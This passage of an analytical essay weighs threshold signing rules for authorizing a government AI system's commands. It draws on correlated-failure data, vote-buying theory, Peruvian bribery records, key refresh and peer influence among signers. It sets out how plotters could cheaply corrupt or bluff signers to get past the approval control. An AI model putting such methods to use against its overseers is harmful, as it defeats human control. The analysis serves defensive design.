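| 6-of-7 | 0.00027 | 0.0050 |
| 7-of-7 | 0.000027 | 0.0050 |

Raising the common-cause share to 10.5% makes the pairwise correlations match exactly and hardly changes the table. The risk is higher with the shared probability at low thresholds, because it often corrupts three or four signers. At high thresholds the common event carries more risk, 18 times as much under 6-of-7. To choose between the two columns, a government would need to know how often five, six or seven signers fail together.

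### When correlation helps

Torrado proves that, for fixed individual probabilities, dependence cannot improve or worsen all the thresholds at once. This is because the values of W for every threshold from 1 to n add up to the average number of corrupted signers, which is n × a whether or not signers tend to be corrupted together. For the seven signers, the total is always 0.35. A correlation of 0.1 raises W for every threshold from two to seven, so it must lower W for the 1-of-7 rule, in this case from 0.30 to 0.24.

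The unanimous rule is the one that blocks fewer commands when absences are correlated. Under 7-of-7, a single absence blocks the command, so further absences do no more harm. If absences cluster on the same occasions, all seven signers are present more often. With ρ = 0.1, B falls from 0.52 to 0.43. A customer of exida, a safety-engineering company, was puzzled by the same effect in a system that needed all four of its parts, where increasing the beta factor made failure less likely.

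Common causes of absence can raise or lower B under near-unanimous rules. Under 6-of-7, B rises from 0.15 to 0.18 if the signers share an uncertain unavailability probability, but falls to 0.14 if a tenth of their absences come from an event that removes everyone. A government that wanted unanimity for its most dangerous commands could have its signers travel and take leave at the same time, so that the full panel is available on more days. This would also give an enemy more chances to remove them all in a single attack.

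## What records of shared failures show

The value of requiring a sixth signature depends partly on how often a single event would corrupt six signers. No government appears to have published data for estimating this, but engineers have counted shared failures in computer networks, nuclear plants and offshore platforms. In most of these failures, machines did not respond when needed, so the records are more useful for estimating B than W.

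### Large events do most of the damage

*Subtleties in Tolerating Correlated Failures in Wide-area Storage Systems* (Nath, Yu and colleagues, 2006) analysed failures in three groups of computers: about 277 machines in a research network called PlanetLab, 130 public web servers, and about 30 machines in a second research network. Monitoring programs checked the machines every 1 to 20 minutes for four to twenty months. All machines that stopped responding between the same two checks counted as one event.

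Most events affected only a few machines. As the size of an event grew, its frequency fell steeply at first and then much more slowly, so Nath and colleagues fitted the sum of two exponential curves:

P(i) = (1 − q) · c₁ · r₁ⁱ + q · c₂ · r₂ⁱ

Here P(i) is the probability that an event takes down i machines, and c₁ and c₂ make each curve's probabilities add up to one. For the web servers, q was 0.0012, r₁ was 0.4 and r₂ was 0.98, so an event that takes down one more machine is 60% less likely on the first curve but only 2% less likely on the second. The researchers suspect that the first curve reflects software bugs and local network faults, and the second reflects attacks, computer worms and failures of large internet providers.

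They then simulated a storage system that splits data into n pieces, any m of which can rebuild it. When fewer than m pieces are reachable, the data is unavailable, which corresponds to a blocked command. Under a 16-of-32 scheme on the web servers, the data was unavailable 0.03% of the time. That figure did not change when they removed every event that hit 15 or fewer machines, about 99% of all events.

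*Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* (Ford, Labelle and colleagues, 2010) covers a year of records from tens of Google storage clusters, each with 1,000 to 7,000 machines. About 37% of failures came in bursts, with each machine failing within two minutes of the one before. Bursts that hit between 1% and 10% of a cluster were rare, but they caused most of the unavailability under every storage scheme that could survive the loss of one machine.

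Avoiding machines that had failed together before made almost no difference to availability when Nath and colleagues tested it. They grouped machines according to the first half of each record, stored each piece of data in a different group, and measured availability over the second half. Machines that had often failed together in small events tended to do so again, but in large events past failures did not help to predict future ones. A government that chose signers who had never been absent or deceived together might likewise protect itself only against small events.

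Spreading copies across machines that do not share a known cause of failure worked better. Ford and colleagues estimate that data lasts 77 times as long with two copies in each of two data centres as with four copies in one. This estimate assumes the two centres fail independently, which would be much less safe to assume of two ministries that answer to the same leader.

### When the better design becomes the worse one

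Engineers often measure availability in "nines". Data that is available 99.9% of the time has three nines, and each additional nine means it is unavailable a tenth as often. A B of 0.001 is therefore three nines, and 0.0001 is four.

Nath and colleagues compared an 8-of-16 scheme with a 1-of-4 scheme, using simulated machines that ran for ten days on average before failing and took a day to recover. Data stored under 8-of-16 was unavailable about 30 times less often than data stored under 1-of-4 when the machines failed independently, but about 100 times more often when their failures were as strongly correlated as those of the web servers.

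The reason is that the 8-of-16 scheme fails after losing nine of its machines, while 1-of-4 fails only after losing all four. If an event takes down a random fifth of all machines, each scheme has roughly a 0.15% chance of failing. If it takes down three fifths, the chance is about 72% for 8-of-16 but 13% for 1-of-4. Large events remove that many machines at once, which independent failures rarely do.

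For wrongful authorizations, the matching choice is between a 9-of-16 rule, which takes nine corrupted signers to defeat, and a 4-of-4 rule, which takes four. If signers are independent and a = 0.05, W is nearly 400 times smaller under 9-of-16. If events that corrupt most of a government are a serious possibility, the 4-of-4 rule could be safer against illegitimate commands, but it would block about a third of legitimate ones when u = 0.10.

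Ford and colleagues found an even larger reversal. They fitted a model to the failures at Google and estimated how long data would last, on average, before becoming unavailable:

| Scheme | Days if failures were independent | Days with the observed bursts | Overestimate from assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-2 | 500,000 | 147,000 | 3 times |
| 1-of-3 | 1.35 billion | 6.8 million | 200 times |
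| 1-of-4 | 2.75 trillion | 140 million | 20,000 times |
| 8-of-12 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 51 million | 350 million times |
| 9-of-13 | 9.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2.4 million | 3.8 billion times |

If failures are assumed to be independent, 9-of-13 lasts more than 3,000 times as long as 1-of-4, but with the observed bursts of failures, 1-of-4 lasts 59 times as long. The model is approximate, but in two clusters where the researchers could compare its predictions with measured times, it was wrong by factors of about three and five, far too little to explain the reversal.

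Bursts also reduce the value of quick repairs. Under a 6-of-9 scheme, repairing machines 10% faster would cut unavailability by 19% if there were no bursts. With bursts, even a 90% reduction in repair time cuts it by only 6%. Replacing absent signers quickly may therefore have little effect on B if most of the risk comes from events that remove much of the panel at once.

Including shared failures in a model does not help much if the model gives them all the same size. The formula for Glacier, a storage system, assumed that each large event would hit a fixed fraction of the machines. With the fraction set at 45%, it predicted seven nines of availability for a 6-of-32 scheme, but Nath and colleagues found that the scheme achieved only slightly more than five on the web servers. With the fraction set at 65%, the formula never overestimated availability, but it called for 6-of-31 to reach three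 nines when 6-of-9 was enough. The beta-factor model also gives all shared failures the same size.

The mix of event sizes also explains why larger groups soon stop helping. When the scheme required half the pieces, going from 20 pieces to 60 on PlanetLab added less than half a nine of availability. In the real records, adding pieces soon made small events harmless, and most of the remaining risk came from the rarer large ones. In simulations where every event had the same size, adding pieces kept improving availability at a steady rate.

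The same team used its two-curve model to design a working storage system for PlanetLab. For a target of 99.9% availability, the software selected seven copies of each item, any two of which were enough. The system achieved 99.927% over eight months. This is good evidence that records of past failures can guide the choice of a threshold, at least where failures are frequent. The threshold could be as low as two because the designers accepted a small chance of reading out-of-date data, a much less serious risk than letting two officials command an army.

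### Estimating what almost never happens

Nuclear regulators have a harder estimation problem, because nuclear plant equipment rarely fails and a complete failure of a safety system could be catastrophic. Idaho National Laboratory estimates alpha factors for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Each alpha factor is the fraction of failure events in which a given number of components fail. The laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* lists the event and equipment reports its analysts search.

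*Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) explains that two analysts then classify each event, and a risk analyst and outside experts review the results. The analysts record how many parts failed, using fractions if the report leaves room for doubt. One event in a pair of parts, for example, counts as 1.8 single failures and 0.1 of a double failure. Because plants install parts in groups of different sizes, the analysts also estimate what each event might have been in a larger or smaller group. The pooled results provide a prior, or starting estimate, which the analysts adjust using the record for a particular type of equipment.

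The records for 1997 to 2015 contain 268 common-cause events and about 7,500 independent failures. Only three of the common-cause events happened in groups of seven, and none disabled all seven parts. The estimated alpha factor for losing all seven is still 0.00009, which corresponds to 0.95 of an event. Of that, 0.72 comes from converting partial failures in groups of all sizes and 0.23 from a curve fitted to complete failures.

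The estimate for losing all eight parts in a group of eight is 2.6 times higher, at 0.00024. The difference seems to be an artefact, since it would be odd for eight parts to fail together more readily than seven. The method multiplies the fitted curve by the number of events recorded at each group size, and there were 32 events in groups of eight.

Applying the alpha factors for groups of seven to the seven signers, with a = 0.05, gives the chance that a single event corrupts enough of them:

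| Rule | W, independent | W from single events, nuclear alpha factors | W, shared probability with ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7 | 0.00019 | 0.0017 | 0.0067 |
| 5-of-7 | 0.000006 | 0.0007 | 0.0016 |
| 6-of-7 | 0.0000001 | 0.0002 | 0.00027 |
| 7-of-7 | 0.0000000008 | 0.00003 | 0.000027 |

Common causes account for less than 5% of each part's failures in these data, but they make W under 5-of-7 more than 100 times as high as it would be if signers were independent. W keeps falling as the threshold rises, as in the beta-binomial model. This supports that model only weakly, because the conversion to larger groups assumes that each additional part would have had a fixed chance of surviving.

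That assumption has a large effect. The laboratory estimated the alpha factor for losing all seven parts at 0.0103 using data from 1980 to 1995, and at 0.000117, 88 times lower, using data from 1991 to 2007. Over the same two periods, the estimate for losing both parts of a pair fell by less than half. For the later estimates, the analysts dropped the early years, when common-cause events were more frequent, but they also lowered the maximum assumed chance that an additional part would fail, from 0.85 to 0.5. The published figures do not separate the effect of safer plants from the effect of changed assumptions.

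As safety improves, there are also fewer shared failures from which to estimate their probability. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001 but only 13 in 2017–2020. The later period is a year shorter, but the yearly rate still fell from 32.8 to 3.3. The number of complete failures fell from 25 to 2. The authors expect estimation to become increasingly difficult and suggest that it may need a new method.

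For some equipment, the record of shared failures is almost empty. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, found that only five US plants had two or more turbine-driven pumps of a kind that supplies emergency cooling water. These pumps had no common-cause events and at most one independent failure in 15 years, so their published alpha factors are essentially the prior. An official looking up these numbers could easily mistake them for measurements of the pumps.

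### Different answers from the same records

Offshore platforms have more failures to count, but the results still depend heavily on how analysts count them. Hauge and colleagues at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations and recommended common-cause shares (beta factors) of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment. The industry's 2013 handbook had used 5% to 7%, partly because earlier values came from expert judgement and the nuclear industry.

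Their data on instruments that measure liquid levels show how much one event can change the estimated common-cause share. Of 54 dangerous failures, 13 occurred in three shared events, which disabled nine, two and two instruments. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a share of 24%. Counting each shared event as only two failures gives 13%, and a third method, which accounts for group size, gives 18%. Without the event that disabled nine instruments, the first method would give 9%.

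The common-cause share for shutdown valves also varied between installations, from 5% at one site to 40% at another. In the seven-signer example with a = 0.05, if every shared event corrupted the whole panel, W would be at least 0.0025 with the lower share and at least 0.02 with the higher. The share varied eightfold among similar valves in one country's oil industry, so a government has little reason to trust an average taken from another country's officials.

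Even these records probably miss some shared failures. Hauge and colleagues found many that plant staff had not recognised as shared, even though several alarms or tests had revealed the same fault. But the researchers counted failures as shared if they had the same cause, even when the parts belonged to different safety systems, which may make their estimates too high for any one system.

### Failures that come with the emergency

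Some of the conditions that create a need for safety equipment also disable it. The 2026 review by Ma and colleagues found that prior alpha factors for environmental causes, such as fire, debris and extreme temperatures, were two to three times the generic ones. For extreme conditions alone, Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, counted 21 common-cause events against about 64 independent failures. The alpha factor for losing both parts of a pair was 0.219, around ten times the average.

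Wishart and colleagues, who work for an electricity research institute and the reactor company Westinghouse, argue that analysts should stop treating these events as random common-cause failures. For example, debris that clogs a plant's water intake can force the reactor to shut down and disable the pumps that should then cool it. They would model the pump failures as a consequence of the debris. This moves the risk to another part of the analysis, whereas deleting such events from the statistics would make plants look safer.

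The same reasoning applies to u. If a government needs its AI system most during an attack on the capital, the relevant u is the chance that a signer is unavailable during such an attack, which could be far higher than the yearly average. Routine drills may not reveal the difference. On one offshore platform, all the emergency valves on the pipes to the seabed closed at normal pressure, but none would have closed at low pressure, when the platform would have needed them.

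Separating failures by cause makes the estimates more relevant but bases each one on fewer events. Wishart and colleagues found that about a quarter of the cause-specific estimates had an error factor above 20, meaning the upper limit was more than 20 times the middle estimate. They consider such values effectively undetermined and suggest asking experts instead.

### Machines do not conspire

None of these records measures corruption among officials. The nuclear database has a category for human causes, with prior alpha factors up to 25% below the generic ones, but this category covers mistakes such as skipping a maintenance procedure. It counts the machines that a person's mistake disabled, so it provides no evidence about how often several people fail together.

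An online attacker caused some of PlanetLab's largest failures and is the closest thing to an adversary in the records. That attacker had no reason to care how many pieces a storage scheme required. Plotters facing a 5-of-7 rule, by contrast, would try to recruit five signers, and might try for six if the government raised the threshold. The number of officials corrupted together could therefore depend on m, whereas the calculations for machines assume that the sizes of shared failures are fixed.

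Unlike pumps and valves, officials can also persuade and pressure one another. The dependence in corruption among signers therefore seems likely to be at least as strong as the dependence found among machines, though no record establishes this.

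## An adversary who chooses targets and can try again

Plotters who choose whom to approach can look for the signers who are easiest to corrupt, rather than wait for enough signers to fail by chance, and stop once they have m of them. The average signer's corruption probability is then a poor guide to the danger, which depends on how hard it is to corrupt the m easiest signers.

### The cheapest m signers

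Suppose that each signer has a price. Researchers who study vote buying use the word broadly. According to *The Complexity of Online Bribery in Sequential Elections* (2019), the price could be cash, or the "shoe leather" cost of sending people to change a voter's mind sincerely. For an official, it could also be the work of finding blackmail material or forging a convincing briefing. Removing a signer, by killing or isolating them, has a separate price. The following prices are illustrative, in millions of dollars:

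| Signer | Price to corrupt | Price to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | 2 | 4 |
| Defence minister | 3 | 12 |
| Army chief | 4 | 14 |
| Agency head | 6 | 5 |
| Auditor | 8 | 3 |
| Opposition leader | 10 | 6 |
| Senior judge | 16 | 2 |

Under a 4-of-7 rule, plotters would corrupt the first four, for a total price of 15. Four signers at the average price of 7 would cost 28. Doubling the prices of the auditor, the opposition leader and the judge would leave the total at 15, but raising the attorney general's price from 2 to 6 would increase it to 19. A government with a limited budget for protecting signers should therefore spend it on those who are easiest to corrupt.

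An enemy who wants to block a legitimate command must remove n − m + 1 signers and will also choose the cheapest:

| Rule | Cheapest wrongful authorization | Cheapest blocked command |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7 | 9 | 20 |
| 4-of-7 | 15 | 14 |
| 5-of-7 | 23 | 9 |
| 6-of-7 | 33 | 5 |
| 7-of-7 | 49 | 2 |

Requiring five signatures instead of four divides W by 32 in the binomial model, but here it raises the plotters' costs by about half. W now depends on how likely a plotter is to be able to afford the m cheapest signers, and a plotter who can raise 15 million may well be able to raise 23 million.

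Adding a signer can make the plotters' task easier. If an eighth official has a price of 1 and the threshold stays at four, the cheapest wrongful authorization falls from 15 to 10. Raising the threshold to five as well brings the cost to 16, just above the original 15. If the eighth signer's price is 6 or more, the cost under a 4-of-8 rule stays at 15. In the binomial model, by contrast, every extra signer raises W if m stays the same.

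Requiring the judge to be one of the four signers would raise an enemy's cost of obtaining a wrongful authorization to 25, which is higher than under 5-of-7. But the enemy could then block every command by removing the judge, at a cost of 2.

### What Montesinos paid

Records from Peru show what it cost to bribe some officials. In the 1990s Vladimiro Montesinos, the secret-police chief under President Alberto Fujimori, bribed politicians, judges and media owners, and kept their receipts and videotapes of the meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare the bribes.

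Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to join Fujimori's party and five more to stay in their own parties as informants. He did not need the other 52. He paid most of the politicians between $5,000 and $20,000 a month, and the whole majority cost less than $300,000 a month. On the Supreme Court, he needed only three of the five judges.

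Bribing television channels cost Montesinos more than $3 million a month. He had to buy every widely watched channel because any one of them could have exposed him. Silencing television was therefore like meeting a unanimous rule, whereas he could have formed a majority in Congress from many different groups of opposition members. McMillan and Zoido argue that politicians and judges were cheap partly because Montesinos could replace anyone who asked for too much. They also note that the channel owners were richer and that television mattered more to the government's survival, so the threshold explains only part of the difference in price. A small cable channel that Montesinos had not bribed eventually broadcast the tape that brought the government down.

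This suggests that a signer's price depends on the rule. A signer whom the plotters can easily replace may have to accept less.

### Bribes that pay only for a decisive signature

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2007) shows that an outsider who can reward decisive votes differently from other votes can capture a committee at almost no cost, even if every member opposes the outsider's plan.

Suppose that each of the seven signers would lose the equivalent of $10 million if a particular illegitimate command went through. Under a 4-of-7 rule, a plotter promises each of them one dollar for signing, plus $10 million if the signature proves decisive, which happens when exactly four people sign. Each signer then faces these outcomes:

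| How many of the other six sign | Outcome of refusing | Outcome of signing |
|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | Nothing | Gain $1 |
| Exactly three | Nothing | Lose $10 million, receive $10 million and $1 |
| Four or more | Lose $10 million | Lose $10 million, receive $1 |

Signing is better by one dollar in every row, so each signer does best to sign, no matter what the others do. All seven sign, no signature is decisive, and the plotter pays seven dollars for a command that costs the signers $70 million. Making the offer to only five signers would work just as well. With only four, every signature would be decisive and the plotter would owe $40 million.

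The method fails under a unanimous rule because every signature is then decisive. The plotter would owe each of the seven signers $10 million under 7-of-7, but only seven dollars in total under 6-of-7. In a 2004 draft of the article, Dal Bó observes that a threshold below unanimity can also defeat the method if some members refuse all bribes. If two of the seven signers are incorruptible, a plotter facing a 5-of-7 rule needs all five of the others and must pay each the full $10 million. Under 4-of-7, the plotter needs only four of those five, so the cheap method works again. This could be a reason for a government to set m at the number of signers it thinks are open to bribery, though it would seldom know that number.

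The calculation assumes that signers care about what happens to the country but not about their own part in it. Guilt and fear of punishment would also raise the price. If each signer demanded a further $2 million for these before signing an illegitimate command, the plotter would have to pay the five signers an extra $10 million in total. The fear of punishment may be weak in a coup, since a signer who helps the plotters win has little reason to expect prosecution.

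Secret ballots help because the plotter cannot see whose vote was decisive. The plotter can then pay only according to the result, which costs slightly more than $40 million under the 4-of-7 rule. Dal Bó recommends secrecy unless voters answer to well-informed people who will punish a bad vote. But secrecy is hard to achieve with cryptographic keys because a signer, unlike a voter in a booth, can prove their cooperation by handing the key to the plotter. Hiding who signed would also make it harder for investigators to find the corrupt signers afterwards.

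The promises must also be credible. Courts will not enforce a bribe, and a plotter who has just gained control of an army can refuse to pay. In an earlier, longer version, Dal Bó (2000) considers three voters who know all the offers and believe them only up to the value of what the outsider stands to gain. If that gain exceeds the combined losses of some pair of voters, the outsider can still win for almost nothing. If each voter would lose $10 million, for example, a prize worth more than $20 million is enough. Montesinos made his deals credible without courts. The tapes incriminated the people he paid, and he had shown that he would punish defectors when he had the owner of one television channel stripped of his citizenship and his company.

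Signers can't protect themselves just by agreeing to refuse, because each would still gain a dollar by breaking the agreement. They would need a binding agreement that punishes anyone who signs, which Dal Bó sees as one function of political parties. Another defence is to let signers vote secretly, before the main decision, on whether to require unanimity. This prevents the plotter from capturing the decision for free, but if the switch itself needs unanimous support, the plotter can block it by compensating one signer. If any one signer can force the switch, the plotter must compensate all of them, but each signer can then also veto legitimate commands.

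Even simple bribes become cheaper when signers doubt that their votes will be decisive. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* analyses a three-member committee under majority rule and a buyer who pays a fixed sum for each favourable vote. The buyer does not know how much each member would lose if the buyer's plan passed. If each loss is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $1 million, paying each member slightly more than $296,000 guarantees that all three accept, for a total of about $889,000. Buying only two members would cost about $2 million, because each would know that the plan depended on their vote whenever the other accepted.

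The evidence that buyers behave this way is indirect. In *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, Fehrler and Schneider (2019) found that participants playing lobbyists bought more votes than a bare majority, as a related theory predicts. Montesinos also bought two more defectors than he needed, and McMillan and Zoido suggest that the surplus kept any one member from demanding more. He still paid all of them every month, so capturing Congress was cheap but not free. Dal Bó's result is best read as a warning that the sum of the signers' individual prices can greatly overstate the cost of corrupting a panel.

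### More than one attempt

Plotters who fail may try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability W and the attempts are independent, the chance that one attempt fails is 1 − W, and the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − W)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − W)ᵏ

When k × W is small, this is close to k × W. For the seven signers with a = 0.05, the results are:

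| Attempts | 3-of-7 | 4-of-7 | 5-of-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0038 | 0.00019 | 0.000006 |
| 10 | 0.037 | 0.0019 | 0.00006 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.019 | 0.0006 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.006 |

The stakes ratio R already includes the number of illegitimate attempts per year, so a government that uses R should not multiply W by k as well.

Repeated attempts on the same people are unlikely to be independent, and assuming that they are can overstate or understate the plotters' chance of success. If some officials would take any bribe and the rest would take none, the chance of success with the same panel stays at W however often the plotters ask. A failed attempt can also lead an honest signer to raise the alarm, although that requires someone willing to listen. McMillan and Zoido point out that honest judges in Peru would have struggled to expose the corrupt ones because Montesinos controlled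 most of the media.

Repeated attempts are more dangerous if plotters keep what they gain. A stolen key still works the next month, and an official who has taken one bribe is open to blackmail. If each attempt has a 5% chance of capturing each remaining signer, and captured signers stay captured, then after ten attempts each signer has a 40% chance of having been captured. The chance that the plotters hold at least four of the seven is then 29%, compared with 0.19% under the formula for independent attempts.

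### Tenure, rotation and key refresh

The same accumulation happens over a signer's time in office. If a signer has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in each year and never recovers, the corruption probability after t years is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. For a panel whose members all joined together, the 4-of-7 rule gives:

| Years served | a | W |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.049 | 0.00018 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.0023 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.024 |

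Doubling the time served from five years to ten makes W 13 times as high.

Rotation limits this growth. If signers serve seven-year terms and the government replaces one each year, W at the end of any year is about 0.00006. If the government instead replaces all seven together every seven years, W reaches 0.00063 at the end of the cycle, and plotters can wait for that moment. Replacing everyone at once could also let one leader choose the whole panel.

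These figures assume that new signers arrive uncorrupted and that term limits do not make them easier to corrupt. Fujimori's government moved 73% of Peru's judges to provisional posts from which it could dismiss them, and McMillan and Zoido conclude that this left the judges open to pressure. Fixed terms that nobody can shorten or renew would rotate signers without giving a leader this way to pressure them.

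Rotating signers does not by itself cancel their old keys. A departing official may keep a copy, and a thief may have made one years earlier. Shamir's method of splitting a key protects the secret only if thieves obtain fewer than m pieces over the secret's lifetime. In *Proactive secret sharing*, Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues argue that this protection may be too weak for long-lived, sensitive secrets and propose periodically renewing the pieces without changing the secret.

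A 2-of-3 rule shows how this works. Suppose the secret is 5, and the three officials hold the points at x = 1, 2 and 3 on the line y = 5 + 2x, with heights 7, 9 and 11. To refresh the pieces, the officials add a random line that crosses the vertical axis at zero, such as y = −3x. This gives the line y = 5 − x, with heights 4, 3 and 2, which still crosses the axis at the secret, 5. A thief who stole the first official's old piece and the second official's new one would draw a line through heights 7 and 3 and get 11 instead of 5. Real systems use a different kind of arithmetic, in which mismatched pieces reveal nothing about the secret. The officials must also delete their old pieces.

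Suppose a thief has a 0.5% chance of copying each signer's piece in any month, independently of the others. Without refreshes, the thief has about a 40% chance of collecting four of the seven pieces within ten years. With monthly refreshes, the thief must copy four in the same month, and the ten-year chance falls to about 2.6 in a million. Refreshing does not protect against a signer who willingly joins a plot or a device that the thief still controls, because the thief also gets the new piece.

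### Thresholds that change over time

A government could change the threshold as conditions change, instead of renewing the panel or its keys. Ray and Saraswathi extend their static bitcoin model to study this. In one of their examples, a company starts with a 2-of-3 rule for its chief executive, finance chief and operations chief. After a year the rule becomes 1-of-3, in case two of them lose their keys, and after five years the chairman can act alone.

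The model multiplies the owner's chance of having enough signatures by e^(−λt), so that it declines at rate λ over time t. The attacker's chance either declines at rate γ, through a factor of e^(−γt), or grows at that rate, through e^(γt). The best threshold fraction for stage i is:

τᵢ = √([h + g(1 − 2yᵢ/Zᵢ)] ÷ (g h))

The parameters g and h are the same as in the static model. The term yᵢ is the owner's factor added up over the stage, and Zᵢ is the product of the two factors, also added up over the stage.

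If the attacker's access stays constant, yᵢ equals Zᵢ and the threshold should not change, even if the owner loses keys. If both sides lose access, the threshold should fall. With g = 1, h = 2.5, λ = 0.10 and γ = 0.05 a year, it falls from 0.71 in the first five years to 0.50 in the next five.

Ray and Saraswathi report that when the attacker gains access, the threshold should still fall if γ is below λ and rise if γ is above it. They summarise this by saying that thresholds usually fall over time but rise when the attacker gains access much faster than the owner loses it. Their formula does not support the claim that the threshold falls when γ is below λ. When the attacker's factor grows, Zᵢ increases relative to yᵢ from one stage to the next, so the threshold rises for any positive γ. With the same numbers as before but an attacker who gains access, it rises from 0.83 to 0.92, although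 γ is only half of λ. This growth can also last only for a limited time, since the attacker's probability would eventually exceed one.

A standing panel of officials resembles the case in which the attacker gains access over time. The government fills vacancies, so its own access need not decline, while plotters have more time to collect keys and compromising material. A falling threshold suits a wallet that its owner might forget, but on a panel it would make an attack easier the longer plotters waited.

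The binomial model also supports a higher threshold as corruption accumulates. With u = 0.10, R = 1,000 and a 1% yearly chance of corruption, the best rule is 5-of-7 when the signers have all served five years and 6-of-7 when they have served ten. But 6-of-7 blocks far more legitimate commands. Replacing signers and refreshing their keys keeps the probability of corruption low without blocking more commands, so a government should normally do that first and raise the threshold only if it cannot.

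## Approvers who influence one another

Signers can also fail together because they see one another's decisions. A general who sees the defence minister's signature on an order may sign it too, even if the two haven't been deceived by the same forged briefing or approached by the same plotter. Nobody appears to have measured this effect among officials who control weapons or AI systems, so the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, coups, nuclear plants and, most recently, teams of AI agents.

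### Obedience and rebellion

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The stranger was an actor who received no shocks. When volunteers could hear the actor's desperate pleas, 62.5% went on to the maximum of 450 volts, according to W. W. Norton's *Obedience to Authority*. When they could hear only pounding on the wall, 66% did.

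Having an obedient partner could raise that figure. The Dublin Review of Books reports that in one group version, 37 of 40 participants carried on to the end. In that version someone else pressed the switch while the participant did a supporting task, so the rise may have come from both the participant's smaller role and the compliant partner's example. A signer's role is similarly limited, because the command needs several signatures.

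Seeing others refuse had the opposite effect. In *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (1965), Milgram had two actors pose as fellow volunteers and refuse, one after the other, to continue. Most participants then refused too, whereas most of those who faced the experimenter alone obeyed to the end. Because Milgram scripted the actors' refusals, the result shows that one person's defiance can cause another's. The effect may be larger or smaller on a panel of ministers, who know each other and answer to a leader who can dismiss them.

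### Backing the expected winner

The pressure on officers in a coup depends more on calculation. *Seizing Power* (Singh 2014), which draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, treats a coup as a coordination game. Each person wants to do what the others do, and so acts on beliefs about them. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that, on this view, the winner need not have more firepower or public support, as long as others believe that the coup will succeed.

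Suppose an official expects to lose twice as much by refusing to join a plot that succeeds as by joining one that fails. It is then in the official's interest to sign whenever the plot's chance of success is above one third. Under a 4-of-7 rule, an official who sees no signatures would put that chance close to zero. One who sees three knows that one more signature will complete the command, and may fear that a colleague will add it.

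Coup leaders try to create such beliefs, sometimes by bluffing. Singh calls this "making a fact", and Australian Outlook describes plotters persuading senior officers that most of the army has already defected. Singh found a strong correlation between a coup's success and its leaders' ability to project control, but the correlation may overstate the effect of appearances, because projecting control is easier for a faction that really is strong.

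Some signers' approvals may also sway colleagues more than others. Capozza's *When Coups Win* models weight in a coup as coming from arms, command and proximity, and people without these add nothing. An m-of-n rule counts the army chief's and the auditor's approvals equally, but the army chief's could do much more to persuade the next signer.

### Visible and secret approvals

A small model shows what this influence does to W. Suppose that the seven signers answer an illegitimate command one at a time, and that each sees every earlier answer. A signer who has seen s approvals and r refusals approves with probability:

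(0.45 + s) ÷ (9 + s + r)

The first signer approves with probability 0.45 ÷ 9, or 5%. One visible approval raises the next signer's probability to 14.5%, while one visible refusal lowers it only to 4.5%. Larger starting numbers in the same proportion would make signers harder to sway.

The chance that two signers approve and a third refuses is (0.45/9) × (1.45/10) × (8.55/11). If the refusal comes first, the chance is (8.55/9) × (0.45/10) × (1.45/11), which has the same denominators and the same numerators in a different order. Every sequence with the same number of approvals is therefore equally likely, and adding up the probabilities of these sequences gives the beta-binomial formula with ρ = 0.1. This process is Pólya's urn.

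When signers can see one another's approvals, W is therefore the same as when they share an uncertain political climate, which is 0.0067 under 4-of-7. If they instead decide simultaneously and in secret, and nothing else links them, W drops to 0.00019, the same as for independent signers.

A government that knew only how many signers approved each past command could not tell whether its signers were copying one another or responding to the same climate. The distinction matters because secrecy prevents copying but does not remove the influence of a shared climate. It matters even more if the plotters already control one signer, who signs first, so that they need only three of the other six. Their chance of success is 0.22% if those six decide independently and in secret, and 8.2% if the six see the first signature and can be swayed by it. If the correlation came entirely from a shared climate,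 the first signature would not change the others' probabilities of signing, and the plotters' chance would be 1.7% with or without secrecy.

Influence can also block legitimate commands. With u = 0.10 in the same model, one visible refusal raises the next signer's chance of refusing from 10% to 19%, while one visible approval lowers it only to 9%. Under 4-of-7, B rises from 0.0027 with independent signers to 0.021, again matching the shared-climate figure. The model overstates the harm because part of u comes from signers who are dead or out of reach, whom nobody copies. Visible approvals could also reassure a nervous signer more than the model assumes.

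Secrecy also has drawbacks. A signer who spots a forgery cannot warn the others, and Milgram's experiments with rebelling peers suggest that open refusal can protect far more than the model's drop from 5% to 4.5% implies. Secrecy also makes bluffing easier, because a plotter can tell each signer that the other six have signed, and none of them can check.

A government could hide approvals until the signing window closes but circulate objections, with their reasons, immediately. The AI system would also have to contact each signer directly and warn them that any claim about colleagues' approvals is unverified. A corrupted signer could still circulate a false objection to block a legitimate command, so this arrangement suits a government that fears wrongful authorizations more than delay.

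### When extra signers take less care

Signers who never see each other's answers still know that there are other signers. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. One reason was social shirking, in which people put in less effort because they expect others to do the job.

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) gives the numbers in Sagan's example. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop an attack and the guards succeed or fail independently, two guards stop 84% of attacks, four stop 76%, five stop 56% and six stop none.

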